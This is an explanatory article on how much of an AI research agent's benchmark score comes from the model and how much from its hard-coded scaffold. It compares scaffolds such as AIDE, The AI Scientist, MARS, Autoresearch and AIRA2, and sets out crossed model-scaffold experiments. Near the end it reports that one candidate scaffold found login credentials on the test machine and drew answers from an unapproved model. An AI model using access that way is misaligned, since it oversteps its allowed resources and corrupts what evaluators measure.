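# How much of an AI research agent's score comes from the model and how much from its hard-coded workflow

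## What a research scaffold is and why its share of a score matters

An AI research agent does part of the work of a scientist or a machine-learning engineer. Given a problem, it proposes experiments, writes and runs the code for them, reads the results and submits an answer. It consists of a language model, which produces the ideas and the code, and a scaffold, which is the software that sends the model prompts, runs the programs it writes, stores the results and ends the run. Many authors call the scaffold the harness. Developers often build much of the research process into it, including the order of the stages, the number of retries and the rule for choosing which result to submit. When such an agent does well on a benchmark, part of the credit belongs to the people who made those choices, and the score alone does not show how much.

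### One run, step by step

House Prices is a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants predict the sale prices of houses from a table of their features (lot area, style, year built and so on). In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced how one model worked through the task inside AIDE, an open-source scaffold that searches over many versions of a program.

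The scaffold, the code around the model, first prompted it for five separate drafts, each a short plan followed by a Python program, and ran each program as it arrived. Three of the five crashed because they used popular packages that the test machine lacked, XGBoost in two cases and LightGBM in the other. The scaffold sent each broken program back to the model with the error output, and the model replaced the missing package with one the machine had. For improvements, the scaffold took the working program with the best score so far and prompted the model for a better version. The loop ended after 30 programs. The 29th had the best score, and in a graded competition the scaffold would submit that program's predictions.

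The model wrote every plan and every program. Before the run began, people had decided that the model would start with five drafts, build on the best version, and stop at thirty. They had also decided when it would repair a broken version and when it would improve a working one.

They had also decided what the model could see, and the run wasted several steps as a result. Soon after the first drafts, the model tried three times to improve a working program by switching to XGBoost or to CatBoost, a similar package, and all three attempts crashed. XGBoost had already failed twice by then, but the prompt for an improvement didn't mention those failures, so the model repeated the mistake. Someone who saw only the final score might blame the model for the wasted steps.

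Choices like these are integration decisions, which connect the steps of research. They cover what to do next, what to pass from one step to the next, when to go back, which result to trust, and when to stop. A hard-coded decision is an integration decision that the scaffold's designers made in advance and that the code enforces. Choosing a package or a type of predictive model is not an integration decision, because it happens within a single step. In the House Prices run, the language model made those choices itself.

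### Workflows and agent loops

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the process. In a workflow, "predefined code paths" connect the calls to the model, while in an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". By this definition, the House Prices run was a workflow. An agent would have received the competition description and a few tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and chosen whether to look at the data, write a draft, fix it, start again or submit the result. The code would only have run the model's commands and returned the output. This type of scaffold, in which the model picks an action, sees the result and repeats until it decides to stop, is called an agent loop.

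Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they give predictable and consistent results, and agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. It also warns that autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound.

The vocabulary is not uniform. In a later guide, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, "harness" and "scaffold" are synonyms, and an evaluation of an agent is always an evaluation of the harness and the model working together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps the words apart: the scaffolding is the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, while the harness is the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls. Both layers belong to the scaffold in the broad sense. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*,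 write an agent as a pair of model and harness and divide the harness into six parts:

- the interface through which the model observes its surroundings
- the manager of its context, meaning the text it sees at each step
- the control loop
- the interface through which it acts
- the store for the state of the work and its files
- the layer that verifies and governs

Integration decisions can belong to several of these. For example, the stop after thirty programs was part of AIDE's control loop, and the missing record of failed packages concerned context.

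Real systems mix the two designs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Meta in which a workflow chooses which programs to revise and which one to submit, while a model working in an agent loop decides how to make each revision. The workflow keeps a population of candidate programs. Whenever one of its eight workers is idle, it draws a program at random, favoring better-ranked ones, and sends it to that worker for revision. Sometimes it draws two for the worker to combine. The model inside the worker gets no further guidance. It may explore the data, run small trials, read error messages and repair its own code over many steps, and it decides when the revision is ready. The workflow then scores the program on data whose labels the model cannot see. At the end of the search, it picks the final submission using separate data that the search never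 used.

Even a plain agent loop usually contains some hard-coded decisions. Anthropic notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations. Identifying which decisions the model makes and which are hard-coded is therefore more informative than labeling a whole system a "workflow" or an "agent".

### MLE-bench and its measures

AI research agents are commonly tested on MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built at OpenAI from 75 past Kaggle competitions. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded the community-run ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to present-day engineering and for whether they could reproduce the grading. They rated 22 of the competitions as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They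 rated another 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high.

In the standard set-up, the agent gets the competition's description and data, a machine with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It must train a predictive model and produce a file of predictions, and it may not fill in the answers from its own knowledge. A checking tool reports whether the file is valid but gives no score. Grading code then scores the file and finds where it would have ranked on the competition's private leaderboard, which ranks the human entrants on held-back data. Kaggle never released the test answers for many of the competitions, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the training data, which makes the comparison with human entrants approximate.

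The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. Bronze goes to the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams took part, to the top 100 teams when there were between 250 and 999, and to the top 10% when there were 1,000 or more. Because results vary from run to run, Chan and colleagues repeat each experiment at least three times. One pass over all 75 competitions takes 1,800 hours of processor time, which limits how many combinations of model and scaffold a research group can test.

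A medal is all or nothing, so many researchers prefer a finer measure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use percentile rank as their main one:

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place, with 1 the best. In a field of 1,000 teams, 100th place earns a bronze medal and 101st earns nothing, although their percentile ranks are 90.1 and 90.0. A lucky run can therefore change the medal rate while barely changing the percentile. Medals also hide differences between systems on tasks where none comes close to winning one. In *MLE-World* (2026), 12 of the 17 tasks never yielded a gold medal, and one task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all the golds, so the paper bases its conclusions on mean percentile. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) calls nearly the same measure "Exceeds % of Human", and *MLEvolve* (2026)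 calls it "Beat Ratio".

Percentile rank exaggerates small differences when many entrants have nearly the same score. On a task of normalising English text, *MLE-World* reports that an accuracy of 0.964 sits at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. *AgentGA* (2026) points out that a Kaggle leaderboard also mixes serious competitors with casual entries and automated submissions, in proportions that vary by competition. A percentile therefore gives a position among past entries and is a poor guide to human ability.

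Some researchers also depart from the 24-hour limit. *MLEvolve* defaults to 12 hours per task, and *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) includes results for 48 hours. An MLE-bench score is hard to interpret without its time limit.

### One score and three questions

Let S(M, H) be the end-to-end score of model M in scaffold H, averaged over a benchmark's tasks and over repeated runs, with time and hardware fixed. (M may also be a set of models, since some systems give different roles to different models.) *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation with the letter B. In a recent example, *Pro$^2$ Agent* won medals in 57 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, with 48 hours for each, a medal rate of 76.0%. People might use such a score to learn three different things.

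The 76% score directly measures how well the whole system performs. Anyone who plans to run the same models in the same scaffold, on similar tasks and with the same budget, can use it as an estimate of their own results. For that purpose, it doesn't matter which decisions came from the model and which were hard-coded in the scaffold.

The score alone doesn't show how good the model is. Suppose the developers replaced their scaffold with a bare agent loop. The medal rate might fall from the observed 76% to 70%, in which case most of the performance would remain without the designers' workflow, or it might fall to 20%. These two figures are invented, but the observed 76% is compatible with both. Testing a second model in the same scaffold helps only a little, because the scaffold may suit one model better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends testing the same models in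 several scaffolds when the goal is to evaluate the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured when the goal is to evaluate the deployed system.

Agent leaderboards typically give one accuracy per entry, which combines the contributions of the model and the scaffold, as *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes. According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), researchers rarely address directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold. A published score is well defined only as a property of the agent, but Zhang and colleagues add that readers sometimes treat it as a property of the model or as a sign of progress on the benchmark.

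**Could this model organise the research itself?** A workflow run gives no evidence about this, because the model never decides what to do next. In the House Prices run, once the drafts were done, the code chose at random whether to repair or to improve. The model made none of these choices in the thirty logged steps, so the log can't show whether it would have done better or worse than chance. Neither a high nor a low score in such a scaffold shows whether the model could run the project. Testing that requires another scaffold, H′, that hands those decisions to the model, and a comparison of S(M, H′) with S(M, H). A model that writes excellent code at every step and does well in every workflow might still fail when it has to plan 24 hours of work alone.

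### Who needs the other two answers

A company choosing a tool needs only the system's score, but people forecasting the automation of AI research also need to know how much of that score comes from the workflow. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines full automation as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. A hard-coded workflow contains decisions that such staff made earlier, so it would keep working after they left, as long as the research stayed the kind they designed it for. With no staff to write a new workflow for a new kind of project, the forecast depends on whether the model could organise the work without one.

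People still do much of this organising. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Those are integration decisions on the scale of a whole laboratory. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) call end-to-end research projects an obvious gap in the evidence. Their test, InnovationEval, checks whether a model can discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper it has never seen.

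People who set capability thresholds also need to know, before a model is released, how much its score depends on the scaffold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Chan and colleagues offer MLE-bench as a possible measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But a pre-release test measures S(M, H) only for the testers' own scaffold, and other people will later put the same model into other scaffolds. If the score depends heavily on H, the model could pass the threshold with a better scaffold and no further training.

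Some thresholds apply to a whole organisation instead. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026, one such threshold is met if overall progress in capabilities is running, or will run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI plausibly explains the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an assessment by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Measuring the whole system, including the models, their scaffolds and the staff, can settle whether it has, but predicting whether the next model will add to the speed-up requires knowing the model's own share. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, wants to distinguish routine AI development from AI that truly improves itself, and to identify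 the configurations that call for stronger safeguards. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the choice of what to try next comes from people, their code or the model.

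## Listing the decisions a scaffold makes for the model

Before anyone can divide a score between a model and its scaffold, they need a list of what the scaffold decides. Nine integration decisions cover most of what happens between the steps of a research run:

- splitting the task into separate jobs, such as an idea, a program and a write-up
- the order of those jobs
- what passes from one step to the next, including which earlier results the model sees
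- repair: when to fix a broken program, and how often to try
- branching and return: when to start another line of work or go back to an earlier version
- the evaluation signal, meaning the score or judgement that separates good attempts from bad ones
- the choice of the final result
- the budget of time, computing or attempts for each part of the work
- stopping

### How to fill in the list

Each decision is listed as fixed by the code, suggested by a prompt, or chosen by the model. The category depends on whether the model could have done the opposite at that point in the run. If it couldn't, the decision is fixed by the code. If it could, but only by going against an instruction in its prompt, the decision is suggested. If it could and no instruction covers the point, the decision is the model's choice.

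With that test in hand, a reader can go through a scaffold in this order:

1. Find the outer loop, the code that runs from the task description to the submission, and write down every call to a model inside it. In a paper, look for the algorithm box or the methods section.
2. At every fork in the loop, trace the value that settles it. A counter, a timer, a random draw or a comparison of scores points to the code. Text that the model wrote points to the model, though it can only pick among the options the code accepts.
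3. For each call, note what the prompt contains and what it leaves out.
4. Search the prompts for instructions about any of the nine decisions that no code enforces.
5. Collect the limits, probabilities and weights from the configuration files and appendices.
6. Find where the run computes its score and which line picks the submission.
7. Read at least one full log to see whether the model obeyed its prompts.

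Some decisions need two entries because the model and the scaffold's code each make part of them. For example, the model may pick the best of several programs, while the code sets when the model picks and from which candidates.

The code is a better source for this list than the paper, because papers simplify. Jiang and colleagues write that AIDE, the scaffold from the House Prices run, debugs whenever a broken program remains within a certain depth, which sounds as if repairs always come first. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) moved AIDE and five other agents into one shared test framework for *FML-bench* and checked AIDE's search line by line against the original code. They report that AIDE chooses at random between repairing and improving, as the House Prices run showed, and that it does so with a preset probability. That probability controls how much of a run goes into repairs, but it is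 missing from the rule Jiang and colleagues give.

### The AI Scientist, with and without a template

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, turns a research idea into a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both of its versions.

For version 1, a person first writes a code template, a small program that trains a well-known type of model on a standard benchmark. The language model proposes variations on it, each with an experimental plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. The scaffold searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. For a selected idea, the model plans up to five experiments, and the scaffold runs them in order with a limit of 7,200 seconds each. When one crashes, the scaffold sends the code and the error message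 to a coding assistant, up to four times. The results and the model's notes go into a journal, which the model uses to fill in a conference paper template section by section.

The model thinks up the ideas, writes the plan and may plan fewer than five experiments, but it cannot go back to an earlier version of the code. Each change builds on the experiment just before it, so the third experiment starts from the second's code even if the second was a mistake. According to Zou and colleagues, one idea also cannot benefit from another's results, because the scaffold has the model generate the whole batch of ideas before any are tested.

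Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built version 2 to remove these limits. The model now writes its own starting code, and the experiments run through four stages. The first stage is a preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic prototype works. The second tunes settings such as the learning rate, and ends when the training curves have levelled off and the program has run successfully on at least two datasets. The third carries out the main research agenda, and the fourth runs ablation studies, which test how much each component matters. Both of these stages end when their budget runs out.

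Each stage has its own tree search. A node in the tree is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. In every round, the scaffold picks several nodes to extend in parallel. It picks a broken node to repair with a preset probability, and otherwise a working one to refine. At the end of the stage, a language model selects the best node, and the next stage starts from that node alone.

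Yamada and colleagues call the component that manages this process an "experiment progress manager agent". The division into stages and their order would count as the model's decisions only if this agent could skip the tuning, return to the first stage after a disappointing ablation, or add a fifth stage. The published design provides no way to do any of these, so both count as code. The judge's pick counts as a model's choice, although the code fixes when it is made and what the options are. Classifying the decision to end the tuning stage requires checking the source code, since either a formula or a model could determine that a curve has levelled off.

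Sources also disagree about how version 2 chooses among working nodes. According to the 2025 paper, a language model guides the choice by weighing the nodes' scores, training behaviour and plots. Zou and colleagues describe the choice as deterministic, with the best score always first, and say that the model's journal of past experiments affects only the prompts. Anyone comparing version 2 with another scaffold should check which release produced the score.

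"Template-free" accurately describes the starting code, but it doesn't describe the workflow, which became more elaborate between the two versions. Version 2 added the four stages, the repair probability, special nodes for tuning and ablation, and automatic repeats of the best experiments. Yamada and colleagues say that version 2 has a "looser structure" than agents that follow fine-grained workflow graphs. That is fair for the work inside a stage, where the model designs the experiments and writes the code, but the order of the stages is as fixed as before.

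Small components can also make decisions. In version 2, a model that reads images checks the plots, and a missing label is enough for the scaffold to mark the whole node as broken and eligible for repair. Zou and colleagues removed this check from their copy, along with the literature search and the paper writing, reasoning that these modules take no part in the core search. But under the published rules, the plot check helps determine which nodes the search treats as working, so their version 2 is a slightly different scaffold from the original.

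People can also intervene during a run, so the list needs a fourth entry. Sakana AI's team selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage for the papers it submitted to a workshop, so people, as well as the code and the model, helped choose the final results.

### AIDE: one coded rule around one call

AIDE is the easiest of the six to read, because Jiang and colleagues print its whole loop in nine lines. It keeps every program in a tree T, and at step n it does the following:

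- the coding operator f writes a new program, s_n = f(s, Σ(T)), from the current base program s and a summary Σ of the tree
- the evaluator h gives the program a score, v_n = h(s_n)
- the tree gains the new program and its score
- the search policy π picks the next base program, s = π(T)

After a set number of steps, the loop returns the program with the highest score. The loop calls the language model through f. The paper calls the policy π, which the House Prices run followed, a "simple hard-coded rule".

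The summary Σ carries only scores, settings and debugging hints from step to step, which keeps the prompts short. What it omits can cause problems, as the repeated package failures in the House Prices run showed. The improvement prompt also instructs the model to make exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that its effect on the score is easy to measure. The printed loop doesn't enforce this, as it has no step that would reject a reply with two changes.

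In practice, the model largely controls the evaluation signal, even though h is a function in the algorithm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who reproduced AIDE's set-up, say that its agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores. In their reproduction, they saw bugs in the evaluation code produce perfect scores regardless of the data. Under a greedy rule, such a program becomes the base for every later improvement, and the loop would submit it at the end.

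### MARS: a price on time

*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud AI Research, describes a system with the same three operators as AIDE, for drafting, debugging and improving. Its drafting step follows a fixed sequence called "Design-Decompose-Implement". One prompted agent writes a plan in plain language, a second divides it into modules, and a third codes and tests each module before joining them with a main script. The model decides what the modules are, but the designers decided that there would be modules and that the plan would come first.

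To choose the next program to work on, MARS uses Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the root, it moves at each level to the child with the highest value, which in the standard form of the rule is

average reward of the child's branch + c × √(ln n_parent / n_child)

where n counts visits and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so c sets the balance between promising programs and neglected ones. The reward itself combines accuracy and time. MARS first rescales a program's score M(v) to lie between the worst and the best found so far:

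G(v) = (M(v) − M_min) / (M_max − M_min)

It then adjusts for the running time t(v), as a fraction of the time limit L(v):

R(v) = G(v) × [t(v) / L(v)]^w, with w = −0.07

Because w is negative, shorter runs get a higher reward for the same G. Halving the running time multiplies the reward by 2^0.07, or about 1.05, and a run four times as fast gets about 10% more. A one-hour program with G = 0.80 gets about the same reward as a four-hour program with G = 0.88. Humans chose this trade-off between accuracy and running time, and the model writing the code cannot change it.

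Chen and colleagues took the value −0.07 from a 2019 paper on a different problem, designing neural networks for mobile devices. They also tried two alternatives on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, and both did worse. The first, w = 0, removes the time penalty. The second, w = −0.15, makes halving the time worth about 11%, and the search drifted towards fast, trivial programs.

Because of the rescaling, how heavily the search penalizes time depends on the worst program so far. Take two programs with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.91, the second needing four times as long. If the worst program so far scored 0.50, their G values are 0.98 and 1, and the faster one wins after the time adjustment. If the worst scored 0.89, the G values are 0.5 and 1, and the slower one wins easily. One bad early draft can therefore make the search more likely to reject slow improvements.

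The scaffold also makes decisions through fixed limits. A broken program gets up to ten repairs, and a working one gets two attempts at improvement before the search moves further down the tree. If a set number of working programs brings no new best score, the scaffold allows a fresh draft. Memory depends on the model, the code and the prompt. The model writes short "lessons" by comparing each solution with the best so far, the code keeps the latest 30 in the prompt, and the prompt tells the model to cite any lesson it uses.

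### Autoresearch: a workflow written as instructions

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, wrote most of the scaffold in plain English. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains a small language model and its training code, which the agent may change freely. The third, program.md, contains the instructions, and only the human edits it. The user opens a coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder and tells it to read program.md. The agent then edits the training code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the model predicts unseen text better, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. It can run about 100 experiments in a night.

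This resembles a simplified AIDE that always builds on the best version so far, but the loop depends on the model following its instructions. A model could keep a change that made the score worse, or return to an idea it had dropped. The evaluator's protection also depends partly on the model, because the rule against editing that file is an instruction. The coding agent also has its own scaffold, which manages the text the model sees, so a full inventory has to cover both layers.

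The original file is worth reading because secondhand accounts of its stopping rule conflict. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst who described the instructions as including a criterion for when the agent should stop and report. The software vendor Verdent quotes the file itself, which includes the instruction "NEVER STOP" and directs the agent not to ask whether it should continue. Under that wording, the run continues until a person ends it.

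Verdent also describes a rule of taste, under which a tiny gain that adds ugly complexity isn't worth keeping, but deleting code without losing performance always is. A model has to judge what counts as ugly. When Zou and colleagues moved Autoresearch into their framework, they replaced the written instructions with code that keeps a change only if the score strictly improves. This code would discard a simplification that leaves the score unchanged, even though the original instructions would keep it. The "Autoresearch" results in *FML-bench* are therefore for a workflow, whereas the original is an agent loop with firm instructions.

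How closely a model follows such instructions needs to be measured. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agent tended to settle on the first defensible mechanism and write its report after one shallow pass. An extra paragraph in the prompt, asking it to draw on ideas from other fields, changed where the search started, but the agent still stopped after one pass. The researchers then moved the stopping decision to a loop outside the agent. In one run, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and forced another pass through untried combinations before accepting the conservative conclusion that the baseline should stay. The evidence comes from only a few logged runs, but it shows why a prompt and a coded rule need separate entries even when both are meant to lengthen the search.

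A prompt entry also complicates comparisons between models. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same instructions, budget and starting code for a loop of this kind. The task was to match transcribed recitations of the Quran to its verses. The same instructions can still produce different workflows, because one agent may follow a rule more strictly than the other. A difference in score could then come from better ideas or from a different reading of the rules, and a researcher can distinguish the two only by checking the logs.

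### AIRA2: coded search, free steps

In AIRA2, Meta's hybrid system, the code's random draw of a program to revise depends only on the program's rank. With N programs in the population and r_i the rank of program i (1 is best), the chance of picking it is

p(i) = (N − r_i + 1)^(1/T) / Σ_j (N − r_j + 1)^(1/T)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T, the "temperature", to 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. Among ten programs, the best then has a 45% chance of being chosen, the second 27% and the third 15%, while the bottom five share about 2%. At T = 1 the best would have only 18%. The same T favors the best programs less as the population grows, and among 100 programs the best has a chance of about 6%. So the search concentrates on a few leaders early in the run and spreads out later, with no change in settings. In 15% of cases the code has the model combine two programs.

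AIRA2's code leaves each revision to the model, but it limits any single execution to nine hours and the whole run to a fixed total. It also controls the evaluation signal, which AIDE leaves largely to the model. Before the search, the code splits the labelled data once into 80% for training, 10% for hidden-label scoring during the search and 10% for the final choice. AIRA2 gives the model more freedom than AIDE over repair but less over evaluation, so a single scale of "autonomy" would not capture both differences.

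### The six scaffolds side by side

The entries below describe the published designs. "Model" includes any language model in the system, even where a different one writes the code.

| Decision | AI Scientist v1 | AI Scientist v2 | AIDE | MARS | Autoresearch | AIRA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Code: idea, experiments, paper. Model: the experiments | Code: four experimental stages | Code: draft, debug, improve | Code: design, decompose, implement. Model: the modules | Prompt: edit, train, compare | Code: revise one program or combine two. Model: the rest |
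| Order of steps | Code; model orders its planned experiments | Code | Code | Code | Prompt | Code between revisions, model within them |
| What is passed on | Code: journal. Model: notes in it | Code: one best node per stage, plus a journal | Code: summary of the tree | Code: latest 30 lessons. Model: their content | Model, within its coding agent's limits | Code: one or two parent programs and their records |
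| Repair | Code: up to 4 tries | Code: preset probability | Code: preset probability, limited depth | Code: up to 10 tries | Prompt | Model |
| Branching and return | Code: none | Code: tree search. Model: choice among working nodes (disputed) | Code: best working program | Code: tree search with a price on time | Prompt: back to the last version kept | Code: random draw by rank |
| Evaluation signal | Code: starts from the template's benchmark | Model: its own measurements and a model as judge | Model: its own validation data | Model: prepares the data before the search | Code, protected by a prompt | Code: hidden labels |
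| Final result | Model: writes the paper from the journal | Model: judge's pick (people also filtered the workshop papers) | Code: best score | Code: best solution found | Prompt: last version kept | Code: best score on separate hidden data |
| Budget | Code: 5 experiments, 7,200 seconds each | Code: stage budgets, 1 hour per experiment | Code: number of programs | Code: 24 hours in all, with shorter runs favoured | Code: 5 minutes per experiment | Code: total time, 9 hours per execution |
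| Stopping | Code: end of the plan. Model: its length, up to 5 | Code: criteria for each stage | Code: after the last program | Code: time limit | Prompt: never; a person ends the run | Code for the run, model for each revision |

Measuring the scaffold's share of the score requires an experiment that changes the coded decisions. Counting them isn't enough, because one may affect the score a great deal and another not at all. The table shows which changes are available. Switching from AIDE to AIRA2, for example, changes repair, evaluation and the search policy at once, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

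### What fixed stages gain and what they risk

Designers have good reasons for fixing the stages in advance. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists operational simplicity as the main advantage of sequential systems. Each stage's output is the next stage's input, so a person can open the plan, the journal or the draft paper and find where the work went wrong. Running time is also predictable. In The AI Scientist v1, five experiments of 7,200 seconds each take at most ten hours, excluding repairs.

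Narrow steps also make results easier to interpret. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that tests one hypothesis at a time and keeps or discards each change before starting the next. This takes longer, but every hypothesis gets a clear outcome that the agent can reason about. Jiang and colleagues also argue against leaving everything to one long agent loop, because prompts that include the whole history eventually fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A tree of separate programs with short summaries avoids this problem.

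The main risk is that errors carry over from one stage to the next. Kong and colleagues write that a weak idea leads to irrelevant experiments, incorrect code leads to misleading results, and the writing stage can turn an unsupported claim into a plausible paper. They regard passing work between stages without verifying it as the most important failure of end-to-end systems. The AI Scientist v2 shows how this could happen even with a tree search inside each stage. If the program chosen after tuning contains a subtle mistake, the main experiments and the ablations both build on it, and the workflow cannot return to the tuning stage. The automatic repeats would not catch the mistake, because they run the same code with different random seeds.

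Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that fixed operators, such as one prompt for data analysis and another for feature design, also limit an agent to the actions its designers anticipated, and that each new field needs new prompts. With a single debugging prompt, for instance, an agent can't run a small test, look at the output and try a different explanation. The researchers therefore replaced the operators with an agent loop inside each revision.

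A coded rule can also influence choices that are left to the model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* reports that its keep-or-discard rule "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing" and that this visibly affected the kinds of hypotheses the agent proposed. The model was free to suggest anything, but the loop discarded every change that didn't bring an immediate improvement. An entry of "model" in the table therefore doesn't mean that the model would choose the same way in another scaffold.

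## Estimating both shares by crossing models with scaffolds

Two published research agents usually differ in both model and scaffold, so the gap between their scores combines the effects of both. Researchers can separate these effects with a crossed design, running every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. The scores form a grid with the same scaffold across each row and the same model down each column.

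### Why a grid needs four cells

The smallest useful grid has two models and two scaffolds. Running both models in one scaffold measures the gap between their scores, but that gap could be different in the other scaffold. Running one model in the second scaffold measures how much the change of scaffold affects that model's score. We need to run the other model there too to tell whether the gap between the models is the same in both scaffolds.

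Sometimes they don't. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested open-weight coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. They ran each model ten times in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, and ten times in R2E-Gym, which has more features. At their recommended settings, two of the models solved these percentages of the issues on average:

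| Scaffold | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| nano-agent | 31.4 | 63.5 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 34.9 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 points in R2E-Gym, where it scores 34.9% against 34.4%. If its lead were the same in both scaffolds, it would have scored 66.5% in R2E-Gym. The size of the lead therefore depends on the scaffold. Which scaffold is better also depends on the model, since only DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained inside R2E-Gym, does better there than in nano-agent.

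### Splitting the scores into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give formulas for a complete grid with the same number of runs in every cell. Their own study concerns medical tasks, but the formulas work for any benchmark. They write the score of model m in scaffold h on run r as a sum:

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

- μ is the grand mean, the average of all the scores in the grid.
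- α_m is the model effect: the model's average over all scaffolds and runs, minus μ.
- β_h is the scaffold effect: the scaffold's average over all models and runs, minus μ.
- γ_mh is the interaction: the average of one cell, minus what the grand mean and the two effects predict for it (μ + α_m + β_h).
- ε_mhr is run-to-run noise: the score of one run, minus the average of its cell.

Each effect is positive for some rows or columns and negative for others, and the effects sum to zero. To compare their sizes, the formulas square them and add them up over all the runs. With n_M models, n_H scaffolds and n_R runs per cell, the sums of squares are:

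- SS_model = n_H × n_R × Σ α_m²
- SS_scaffold = n_M × n_R × Σ β_h²
- SS_interaction = n_R × Σ γ_mh²
- SS_noise = Σ ε_mhr²

In a balanced grid, these four add up exactly to SS_total, the sum of the squared differences between every run and the grand mean. Dividing each by SS_total gives its share of the variation. Wang and colleagues also define a combined figure:

harness share = (SS_scaffold + SS_interaction) / SS_total

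In the coding grid above, the grand mean is 41.05. The model effects are ±8.15, the scaffold effects ±6.4 and the interactions ±7.9. Noise between runs accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Without it, the model's share is 39%, the scaffold's 24% and the interaction's 37%. The harness share, which combines the scaffold and the interaction, is therefore 61%. But the interaction belongs to the model as much as to the scaffold, and a "model share" that included it would be 76%. Because both figures include the interaction, a reader who sees only one of them can misjudge whether the model or the scaffold matters more. It is safer to report the model, scaffold, interaction and noise shares separately.

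### What to hold constant

Everything that belongs to neither the model nor the scaffold should be the same in every cell. When Wang and colleagues swap scaffolds, they use the same tasks, exact model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds. They leave each scaffold's prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules as released, because those are what they are comparing. Reasoning effort counts as part of the model, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* treats the same model at high and at minimal effort as two models.

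Some defaults are hard to classify. ZeroClaw, one of the five scaffolds in the medical study, normally stops offering the model tools after it has used them for about 11 rounds. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 so that ZeroClaw could complete the tasks. The change makes the comparison more informative about ZeroClaw's design, but the score no longer applies to the product as shipped. A report should list every such change.

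Researchers should also confirm that each cell ran the intended model. Before admitting a scaffold to their study, Wang and colleagues traced the network connections of one of its runs. This check showed that one candidate, Moltis, had found login credentials on the machine and was getting its answers from a different model elsewhere.

### How many runs and how many scaffolds

With one run per cell, a researcher cannot distinguish interaction from luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models with four scaffolds on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each cell has one trial of 15 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 6.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves one more task than Claude Haiku 4.5 with the "tool-calling" scaffold and three more with the "few-shot" scaffold. This could be an interaction, or two tasks could have gone differently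 by chance. The grid gives better evidence that the "react" scaffold is worse, since it came last with all three models. GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks with it than with tool-calling, a drop of 26.7 points.

The number of runs depends on the noise and on the smallest gap worth detecting. Over their ten runs per configuration, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, did not remove the variation. They recommend running about nine times per agent to detect a 2-point improvement, 36 times for 1 point, and twice for 5 points. These figures follow from a standard approximation:

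n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

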